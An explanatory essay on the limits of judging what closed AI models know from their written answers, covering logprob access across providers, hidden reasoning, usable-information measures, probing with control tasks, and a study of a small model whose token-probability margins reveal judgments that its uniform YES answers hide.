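# Limits of open-ended probing for estimating what closed AI models know

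## What closed models let outsiders see

A closed AI model is a language model that runs only on its developer's own servers. People use it through a chat app, or programmers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), and both return mostly text. OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models are all closed. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and used to compute the model's output. Anyone who downloads the weights can follow every step of that computation.

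Regulators, researchers and business customers have reasons to find out what information a closed model holds. It might be able to supply instructions for a weapon, it might have memorised somebody's medical history, or its developer might have trained it to withhold something. The obvious method is open-ended probing, which means asking the model questions that it answers in its own words and judging its knowledge from those answers. This needs no special permission and little technical skill. But the written answer is only the final output of a long calculation, and outsiders cannot see the earlier steps unless the provider chooses to share them.

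### From prompt to answer

A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. For every token in that vocabulary the network calculates a number, the logit, which is higher the better the token fits as the next piece of text. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it like this:

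$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets.

Suppose someone asks a small model "What is the capital of Australia?" and the only possible next tokens are Sydney, with a logit of 5.0, Canberra, with 4.6, and Melbourne, with 2.5. (These numbers are invented.) At a temperature of 1, the formula gives Sydney a probability of about 57%, Canberra 38% and Melbourne 5%. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token until it draws a special token that marks the end. If someone asked the same question ten times, the model would answer Sydney about six times and Canberra about four.

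Temperature changes each token's chance of being drawn. At a temperature of 0.5, Sydney's probability rises to 69% and Melbourne's falls almost to zero; at 2, Melbourne's rises to 14%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top token every time, so the written answer is always Sydney and the text doesn't show that the model gave Canberra more than a third of the probability. Two related settings remove less likely tokens before the draw. The top_k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

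Providers that report these token probabilities at all usually give them as logarithms, called logprobs, calculated at a temperature of 1. A logprob near zero means the token is almost certain. In the example, the logprobs are −0.56 for Sydney, −0.96 for Canberra and −3.06 for Melbourne.

A model assigns a probability to every token in its answer. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool for reading model outputs together with these probabilities. Berry gave the same prompt about an essay by Italo Calvino to two older closed models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 26th token of Gemini's response had a probability of only 11.76%, while GPT-4o's 26th token had a probability of 49.27%. Across the two responses, each a few hundred tokens long, Berry counted 174 tokens with a probability below 70%. The responses are equally fluent, so a reader can't see these differences from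 the text alone.

### Post-training and hidden reasoning

Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A base model might follow the question about Australia with the answer, or with a second quiz question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the base model into an assistant. This shifts the next-token probabilities. Direct, polite answers become more likely, and so do refusals on some subjects, so the assistant may output "I can't help with that" where the base model would have stated the fact.

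Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer. They sample it one token at a time, as they do other text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. But providers now hide this reasoning. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning, and the user gets either a summary or an empty field. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, asking that model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its response can lead to a refusal, which has its own category.

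Hidden reasoning matters even to an outsider who does receive token probabilities. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $r$ for one particular run of reasoning. The overall chance of the answer is then

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

When a provider reports the probability of the answer token, it reports $P(a\mid q,r)$, which is conditional on the single run of reasoning that occurred. Suppose six runs in ten settle on Canberra and four on Sydney. Once a run has settled on Canberra, the model gives the token "Canberra" a probability close to one when it writes the answer. The logprob therefore doesn't reflect the 60% chance of settling on Canberra, because that choice is made during the reasoning, which the outsider cannot see.

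Other software can also affect the output that an outsider sees. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list system prompts (instructions the provider places before the user's text), output filters, web search, personalisation, and sometimes more than one model behind a single name. If such a product answers "Canberra", an outsider cannot be sure whether the answer came from the network's weights or from a search engine. The original GPT-3, released in 2020, was different because OpenAI hosted the language model without any of these additions.

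The model behind a name can also change from one month to the next. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

### Three levels of access

With text-only access, an outsider who asks for Australia's capital gets one sampled answer, either "Sydney" or "Canberra". The outsider can learn more only by asking again, rephrasing the question, or asking something related.

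Probability access returns token probabilities along with the text. At minimum, the provider gives the logprob of each sampled token. A top-k list is more useful because it adds the most likely alternatives at each position. For example, a user who asks for Australia's capital and receives "Sydney" may see that "Canberra" was almost as likely. These lists are short, and for a token not on the list, the user knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed.

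An auditor would often prefer to choose which token's probability to see. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. To test whether a model's predictions are physically plausible, a researcher compares the probability of "leaves", which would work, with that of "water", which would not. Both words may be far down the list of likely tokens. With user-chosen probabilities, the researcher can score any continuation, including a whole sentence, by adding the logprobs of its tokens in order.

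Someone who has a model's weights can see all of this, as well as the probability of every token in the vocabulary, however unlikely. They can record the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and train a linear probe on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Someone with the weights can also switch off any filter, and train the model further to see what changes.

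A study by Chauvin and colleagues gives one measure of how much information is lost when outsiders see only a model's text, though it was designed to test ways of detecting that a provider has quietly altered a model. They took five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 290 altered versions by adding a little training, adding random noise to the weights or deleting some of them. One test compared average logprobs for a single token of output, with the letter "x" as the whole prompt. A second compared written responses of 50 tokens to 25 prompts, and a third compared scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test was scored by the probability that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. The logprob test reached 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and the written responses 0.670. At the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI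 model, hourly monitoring for a year would cost 14 cents with logprobs, $146 with written responses and $332 with the algebra questions. Detecting a change is much easier than establishing what a model knows, and these models were small. Still, the same calculation produced both the logprobs and the text, and most of the signal was lost in the text.

Logprobs also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt over two weeks in August 2025, the logprob of a given token varied around its average. Other customers' requests processed in the same batch can shift the result slightly, as can differences between the machines that handle successive requests. Averaging several readings therefore gives a more reliable estimate of a small gap between two logprobs.

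### What the main providers return now

OpenAI has alternately restricted and restored access to logprobs. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users found that GPT-5 mini no longer returned the logprobs they had relied on with GPT-4o, and one of them traced the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. The report seems right for the original GPT-5 reasoning models, and it matches an error message that a user quotes in a second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. But the same thread shows that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the logprob of the chosen token when reasoning effort was set to "none". In one user's survey, GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and 5.4 produced server errors when the user asked for two or more. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to accept requests for 20. These are customers'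 experiments on a service that keeps changing, so they show what worked on a given day and little about OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI's documentation for its current model family, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and all logprob settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the model below it, do not offer "none", so outsiders cannot get token probabilities from either model or control its temperature. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", which implies that their logprobs are still available to users who turn reasoning off.

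Anthropic's interface gives outsiders fewer settings to adjust. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a request contains temperature, top_p or top_k. Claude Opus 5 returns one only if any of these has a non-default value, a rule Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's documentation, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. The Sonnet 5.5 guide mentions no setting for token probabilities (logprobs), and Berry, a tool that can connect to Claude, does not list Anthropic among the providers that supply them.

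Until recently, Claude users could also probe a model by prefilling its answer. The user writes the opening words of the reply, and the model has to continue from them. If the reply begins "The capital of Australia is not Sydney but", a model that usually answers Sydney has to give a different answer, which is evidence of what else it knows. Anthropic still accepts prefills on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and some older models. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and its successors reject them, as do Opus 5 and the newest Fable and Mythos models.

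Users of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 can turn off the thinking that comes before an answer if the effort setting is "high" or lower. The model then answers straight from the prompt. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

A developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs on either of the company's two APIs, when Gemini 2.5 Flash had. The reply was that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. A two-line forum reply is weaker evidence than a documentation page, but it agrees with the developer's own tests. It also supersedes Berry's statement that logprobs are available from Gemini 2.0 onwards.

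Outside the three big providers, logprobs are more common, though still in the minority. OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of its reachable endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 per token. These endpoints covered all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models, including the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, whose weights an auditor could download anyway. Because the 23% includes open-weight models, it isn't the share of closed models that return logprobs. The count also dates from 2025, before most of the models described above. A year later, Berry got reliable logprobs through OpenRouter only from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

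All of these interfaces return probabilities only for tokens that the model ranks highly. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has given probabilities for user-chosen tokens, or the full distribution, since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an AI21 Labs model from the same period. They did not survey every provider, but nothing in the current OpenAI or Anthropic guides contradicts them. Providers have commercial reasons for caution, since researchers have used logprobs to extract details of a proprietary model's design.

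Two further kinds of access would help an auditor a good deal. A hosted base model would show the probabilities before post-training, and a fine-tuning service would let the auditor train the model further on their own examples while the provider kept the weights. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning for some earlier models, including GPT-4o, but neither its GPT-6 guide nor Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 guide mentions fine-tuning or a base model. These guides are for customers switching models and wouldn't necessarily list such services, so the omission is weak evidence that they don't exist. An outsider who wants either one therefore has to ask the provider.

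## What it means for a model to have information accessible

Two outsiders can ask a model the same question and reach different conclusions about what it knows if one sees token probabilities and the other sees only text. Psychologists encountered a similar difficulty with human memory. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of words to 929 high-school students. The words were grouped into categories, such as weapons or crimes, and each category's name was read before its words. Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half used sheets that listed the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students who saw the names recalled 19.8 more words on average, an increase of 126%. Both groups had heard the same recording, so the students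 with blank lines must have had many words in memory that they couldn't produce. Tulving and Pearlstone described these words as available but not accessible.

*Expressed* information is what a language model states in a particular answer. *Encoded* information is what the model stores. The evidence that a model encodes a fact is that it produces the fact under at least one condition. *Accessible* information is what a specified observer can get out of the model about a question, with specified means and effort. For instance, a model may encode the name of Myanmar's capital but still answer "I don't know" to a customer in a chat window. Whether the name is accessible to that customer depends on what else the customer can try.

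Saying only that a model believes or doesn't believe that Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar leaves out when the model can use that information. Elga and Rayo (2019) show in *Fragmentation and information access* that the same problem arises for people. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she's the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. If he believes that she lives there, he should manage both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail both. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of what someone knows has to include the conditions under which each piece of information is available. They set this out in an access table, which lists questions or situations alongside the information available in each.

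An access table doesn't describe how a mind or a machine retrieves information, so it suits a closed model, whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Whoever builds the table has to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If every wording of a question had its own row, the table would only list old prompts and couldn't be used to predict the answer to a new one. Elga and Rayo want rows that are narrow enough to account for the person's behaviour and broad enough to be systematic. An auditor might have one row for naming a country's capital and another for naming the country when given the capital, and would add rows for different wordings only if the wording turned out to affect the answers.

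### Measuring usable information

An access table lists what information comes out, but not how much. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a measure and introduces it with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, the encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the message is useless to anyone with an ordinary computer and no key. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to the methods an observer can use.

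Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question and $X$ whatever the observer gets to see, such as a model's written reply, its token probabilities or its activations. The observer also has a set of permitted prediction rules, $\mathcal V$. Each rule $f$ takes $X$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible answer. Two quantities then describe the observer's uncertainty:

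$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the surprisal of the right answer, in bits. It is 1 bit if the rule gave that answer a probability of 50%, 2 bits at 25%, and zero if the rule was certain. The symbol $\mathbb E$ means the average over all the questions, and "inf" means the lowest average that any permitted rule can reach. So $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the observer's uncertainty before seeing anything from the model, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction:

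$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty before}}-\underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)}_{\text{uncertainty after}}$$

Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always choose to ignore $X$, so V-information can't be negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

V-information is an average over many questions. For a single question, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a pointwise version:

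$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g$ is the best permitted rule without the input, and $g'$ is the best one with it. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw, Yangon, Mandalay or Bago, and starts by giving each city a probability of 0.25. The observer can see the model's token probabilities for the four names, and the model gives Naypyidaw 0.6. If the observer's best rule is to adopt the model's figures, the gain is $\log_2(0.6/0.25)$, or 1.26 bits out of a possible 2. If the observer instead sees only text, and the model writes "I don't know", as it would whichever city was the capital, Naypyidaw stays at 0.25 and the gain is $\log_2(0.25/0.25) = 0$.

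Adopting the model's figures isn't always the best rule. Imagine a hundred questions of this kind. On fifty of them the model gives the right city 0.6, and on the other fifty it gives a wrong city 0.6 and the right one only 0.1. An observer who takes the figures at face value gains 1.26 bits on the first fifty and loses 1.32 on the rest, and would have done slightly better by guessing. But an observer who has noticed that the model's favourite is right half the time can give the favourite 0.5 and the other three cities a sixth each. This rule gains 1 bit when the favourite is right and loses 0.58 when it is wrong, an average gain of 0.21 bits. It also needs nothing except the name of the favourite, so an observer with text-only access could use it too, provided the model could be induced to name a city. (Some definitions of hidden knowledge look only at how a model ranks the candidates, and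 so avoid the question of how far to trust its percentages.)

Negative pointwise values can help an auditor find errors in an answer key. When Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring sentences in a set of grammaticality judgements, they found that some were mislabelled. They also trained four small language models for ten rounds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth round, usable information was at its lowest but accuracy was only slightly below its peak, because the models grew less certain of the right answers long before they began to choose wrong ones.

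The same text can hold different amounts of information for different observers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to predict from a listing whether an AI agent would select the product. Listings written after ChatGPT's release gave this model 0.143 bits more information than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest possible increase. Tests with people on the same listings showed little or no change.

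V-information estimates have limits, some of which Frey and Ethayarajh point out. With a large language model, nobody can be sure that training has found the best rule in $\mathcal V$. If four answers are equally likely, the starting uncertainty is fixed at 2 bits, so an observer who uses a poor rule will underestimate the usable information. A low estimate may therefore reflect a poor rule rather than a lack of usable information. The test questions also have to come from the same distribution as the questions that produced the rule, so an estimate from geography questions doesn't apply to chemistry.

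### How computation adds usable information

Elga and Rayo describe a phone book that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s because it was sorted by number instead of by name. It contained the same listings as an ordinary phone book, but hackers could easily use it to find the name that went with a number. With an ordinary phone book, they would have had to read hundreds of pages to do that.

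In Shannon's theory this kind of improvement doesn't register. A theorem known as the data processing inequality states that if $t$ is any calculation on $X$, then

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

A calculation can lose information about $Y$ but can't add any. V-information doesn't obey this rule. If $t$ is decryption and $\mathcal V$ is a set of programs that read ordinary language, Xu and colleagues observe that

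$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)>I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\approx 0$$

Xu and colleagues speak of computation "creating" usable information, while *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating anything new. The two descriptions are compatible, because computation never increases the total information an unlimited observer could extract, but it does increase the part a limited observer can extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematics as an example. Theorems follow from their axioms, so an observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from a proof, but mathematicians learn a great deal from one.

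A language model's weights and its prompt completely determine its token probabilities. Running the model therefore adds no Shannon information, yet nobody could read the capital of Myanmar off a list of several billion weights. Computation turns those weights into something a person can use, and further computation may bring out more. Usable information can also depend on direction. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which underlie modern cryptography and are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name is a milder case, and researchers have found the same pattern in language models.

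### Hints, rare answers and reasoning

Suppose a model names Naypyidaw only after a long hint, which mentions that the military government built the city from scratch and moved there in 2005. Somebody who had never used the model might guess the answer from this. The auditor should therefore subtract what the hint gives away by itself, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide a suitable formula. They wanted to know how much a layer of a network reveals about a word's grammar beyond what the word alone reveals. With $B$ as the hint and $X$ as the model's output, it becomes

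$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,X)$$

If the hint alone would raise a person's confidence in Naypyidaw from 0.25 to 0.5, and the model's output with the hint raises it to 0.9, then the model has contributed $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. Without subtracting the hint's 1 bit, the result would be 1.85 bits.

Tulving and Pearlstone made a similar correction, because a student who reads "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. On one list of 24 words, the students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. They used published figures on which words people associate with each category to calculate that lucky guesses would account for about 0.16 correct words, while the actual difference was 1.7.

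If a model needs a hint to produce a fact, and only someone who already knew the fact could have written that hint, then the fact is accessible to an examiner checking the model but not to a user who wants to learn it.

A fact that appears once in a thousand samples raises a different problem, because the observer needs some way to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. If the fact is the combination of a safe, a thief at the safe can try a thousand sampled answers and has about a 63% chance of opening it. Without access to the safe, the thief would have little idea which answer to believe. Human recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people tried to recall a list of words three times in succession, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests.

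The answer may also have come up by chance. A safe with a three-digit combination has a thousand possible settings, so a model that produces the right one once in a thousand samples is only guessing, and the gain is zero. A four-digit combination has ten thousand settings, so the same success rate is ten times better than chance, a gain of 3.3 bits, even though the model is still wrong 99.9% of the time.

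Sometimes a model works out an answer instead of recalling it. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "MT". Most readers have to think before they find "dreamt", a word they have known how to spell for years. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory for such thinkers, in which more and more of the obvious consequences become available as a person's attention moves. They also borrow a comparison with bookselling, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand.

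A fact that a model derives in its reasoning is accessible to anyone who can use the model with reasoning switched on, but the answer alone doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. Whether the fact was stored or derived hardly matters if the worry is that a model could give somebody instructions for a weapon, because the instructions are equally dangerous either way. It matters a lot when checking whether a model has memorised a patient's medical history, since a model that infers diabetes from a prescription for insulin in the prompt hasn't leaked anybody's records. Where the provider allows it, an auditor can switch the reasoning off and ask again. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer is more likely to come from memory, though the model may still have derived it by combining two facts while calculating a single token.

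### Information that a classifier can read but the model doesn't use

Suppose an auditor with a model's weights trains a linear probe for truth, and it correctly marks "Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar" as true, but nothing the model writes reflects this. The probe may have learned the task mostly from its own training examples, with little contribution from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

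Hewitt and Liang test how much a classifier can memorise by giving it a second, meaningless task. They trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and trained the classifiers again. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a classifier that gets them right must have memorised them. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear classifier and 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's success on the real labels is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

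*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this test because the random task is unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity was misleading for a method that gets the labels from a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that the activations may help with the random task, so a high score on it isn't always due to the classifier.

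Researchers still use this idea, adapting the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. A classifier could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, so the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same point. All 50 classifiers in the main results beat the shuffled version.

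A good score against a control is evidence that the information is in the activations, but the model may never use it. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021. They identified the direction in the activations that a linear probe relied on, removed it, and measured how much worse the model performed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much the model needed that property.

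Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a more detailed test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google. They instructed it to judge factual statements wrongly, took an existing linear probe for truth, and split the model's activations into 16,384 components, called features. When they deleted small groups of features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output, between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On statements they hadn't used to select the features, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. These percentages come from one model of 9 billion parameters giving one-word answers, so they don't carry over to frontier models, but researchers still need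 to test separately whether a frontier model uses the information a probe finds.

A model can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, a linear probe could read the count from activations that no longer had any effect on it. In the middle layers, some activations affected the count even though a linear probe could barely read it from them, so a linear probe that finds nothing is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

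Under the definition used here, a fact that a linear probe can decode is accessible to an observer who has the weights, a set of labelled statements and the time to train a classifier. The labels count as part of the effort, just as a hint does, and if they include the fact itself, the observer has supplied it. This kind of access matters if someone might steal the weights. It is much less relevant to what customers can learn from a chat window, because they can't see the activations.

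How much a model knows therefore depends on the observer, the method and the effort. In the Myanmar example, a customer who asks once and sees only text gets 0 bits about the capital, while a researcher who can read the same model's token probabilities for the four cities gets 1.26 bits. An audit that reports only "the model doesn't know the capital of Myanmar" doesn't specify which of these observers the claim applies to.

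## Why written answers can hide what token probabilities show

The activations in a model's last layer determine its token probabilities, from which the software picks the written answer. Information about the right answer can be lost at either step. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews experiments that used linear probes to read sentence structure from a model's activations, and even the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. If this information doesn't affect the logits, token probabilities won't reveal it. If it affects them without changing the top token, it may show in the token probabilities but not in the written answer.

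Where the loss happens matters to an auditor, because a provider that refuses to hand over its weights might still agree to return logprobs.

### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced one kind of judgment from a model's activations to its written answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 600 million parameters, a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were copies of the valid ones with a single change of meaning, usually a negation, so every question had a definite right answer.

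Qwen3-0.6B answered YES 1,200 times. It also answered YES to 503 other invalid conclusions, which a program had generated by fixed rules. Its accuracy on the balanced set was exactly 50%, and its answers carried 0 bits of V-information because it gave the same answer whether or not the conclusion was valid. An examiner who saw only the text would reasonably conclude that the model can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

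The probabilities behind those identical answers did vary. For each question, Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin between the two possible answers:

$$m=z_{\text{YES}}-z_{\text{NO}}=\ln P(\text{YES})-\ln P(\text{NO})$$

The two forms are equal because the softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same sum, so an outsider who receives both logprobs can compute the margin $m$ without the weights. If the software can output only these two words and picks the likelier one, it outputs YES whenever $m$ is above zero.

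Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 2.8, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.9 and 2.1. All four are above zero, so the model answers YES each time and gets two right. But the valid conclusions tend to have higher margins. The usual measure of this tendency is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one. Here the valid conclusion has the higher margin in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If the examiner instead counts only margins above 2.5 as YES, three of the four answers are right.

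Qwen3-0.6B's real margins had an AUC of 0.887, even though every one of them was positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues call this distance the threshold offset:

$$\text{offset}=\frac{\text{mean of } m}{\text{standard deviation of } m}$$

They then moved the cut-off from zero to about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Under the new rule, a conclusion counts as valid only if the model gives YES at least about 19 times the probability of NO. The questions came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers tested each structure with a cut-off fitted on the other 29. They also got 81% by setting the cut-off at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

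A linear probe trained on the activations of the model's 18th layer did better still, with an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. So most of the information reached the token probabilities, but the model lost all of it when it turned those probabilities into a word.

Not all of the linear probe's score reflects logic. A negated sentence can sound odd on its own, and when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a linear probe still scored 0.817. But some invalid conclusions only swapped who did what to whom, which leaves an ordinary sentence. On these, a linear probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model must have compared at least some conclusions with the premises.

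### What shifts the threshold

Villuri and colleagues varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across the 90 combinations whose answer words had a meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations it was no better than chance. The AUC of the margins changed much less. So when an examiner rewords a question and gets a very different score, the model's tendency to answer YES may have changed while its ability to tell the cases apart hardly has. A cut-off fitted to one wording also works less well for another, so an auditor would need to refit it for each prompt.

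Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the cut-off. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, and accuracy reached 81.4%. This fix doesn't require access to token probabilities, so a customer with only a chat window could use it.

Letting Qwen3-0.6B reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the extra computation must have improved the judgment itself. In this test, the written answer after reasoning was more accurate than the token probabilities of an immediate answer, and about as accurate as a linear probe on the activations behind that immediate answer. For models that always reason, outsiders may lose less by not having logprobs than the all-YES result suggests.

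The offset didn't come from post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6, while the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had one close to zero. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about models that developers have trained to withhold an answer.

Larger models in the same family did much better, as Villuri and colleagues' results show:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
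|---|---|---|---|
| Freely written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Likelier of YES and NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted cut-off, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Once models reached 4 billion parameters, the fitted cut-off no longer helped, because the margins were already centred near zero. The 8B model's written answers scored worse than the 4B model's. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining replies was 93.7%. Someone who saw only the total score would have mistaken a failure to follow the answer format for a failure of logic.

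### Miscalibrated, misaligned or absent

When written answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a linear probe to distinguish three possible causes.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of a linear probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off, or worked examples |
| Misaligned | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
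| Absent | Low | Equally low | Nothing that was tried |

A miscalibrated model ranks the cases well, but its margins fall on one side of the cut-off. In a misaligned model, the activations contain the answer, but the calculation that produces the logits doesn't use it. If the answer is absent, a linear probe finds no more information than the margin provides, although the model could still hold the information in a form the probe can't read.

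Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers were mainly miscalibrated, with some misalignment, since the linear probe scored 0.076 higher than the margin. To test whether the method would also identify absent knowledge, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the linear probe 0.581, and they classed the knowledge as absent. With two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704, so the model had computed part of the answer, but some of that information wasn't reflected in the logits.

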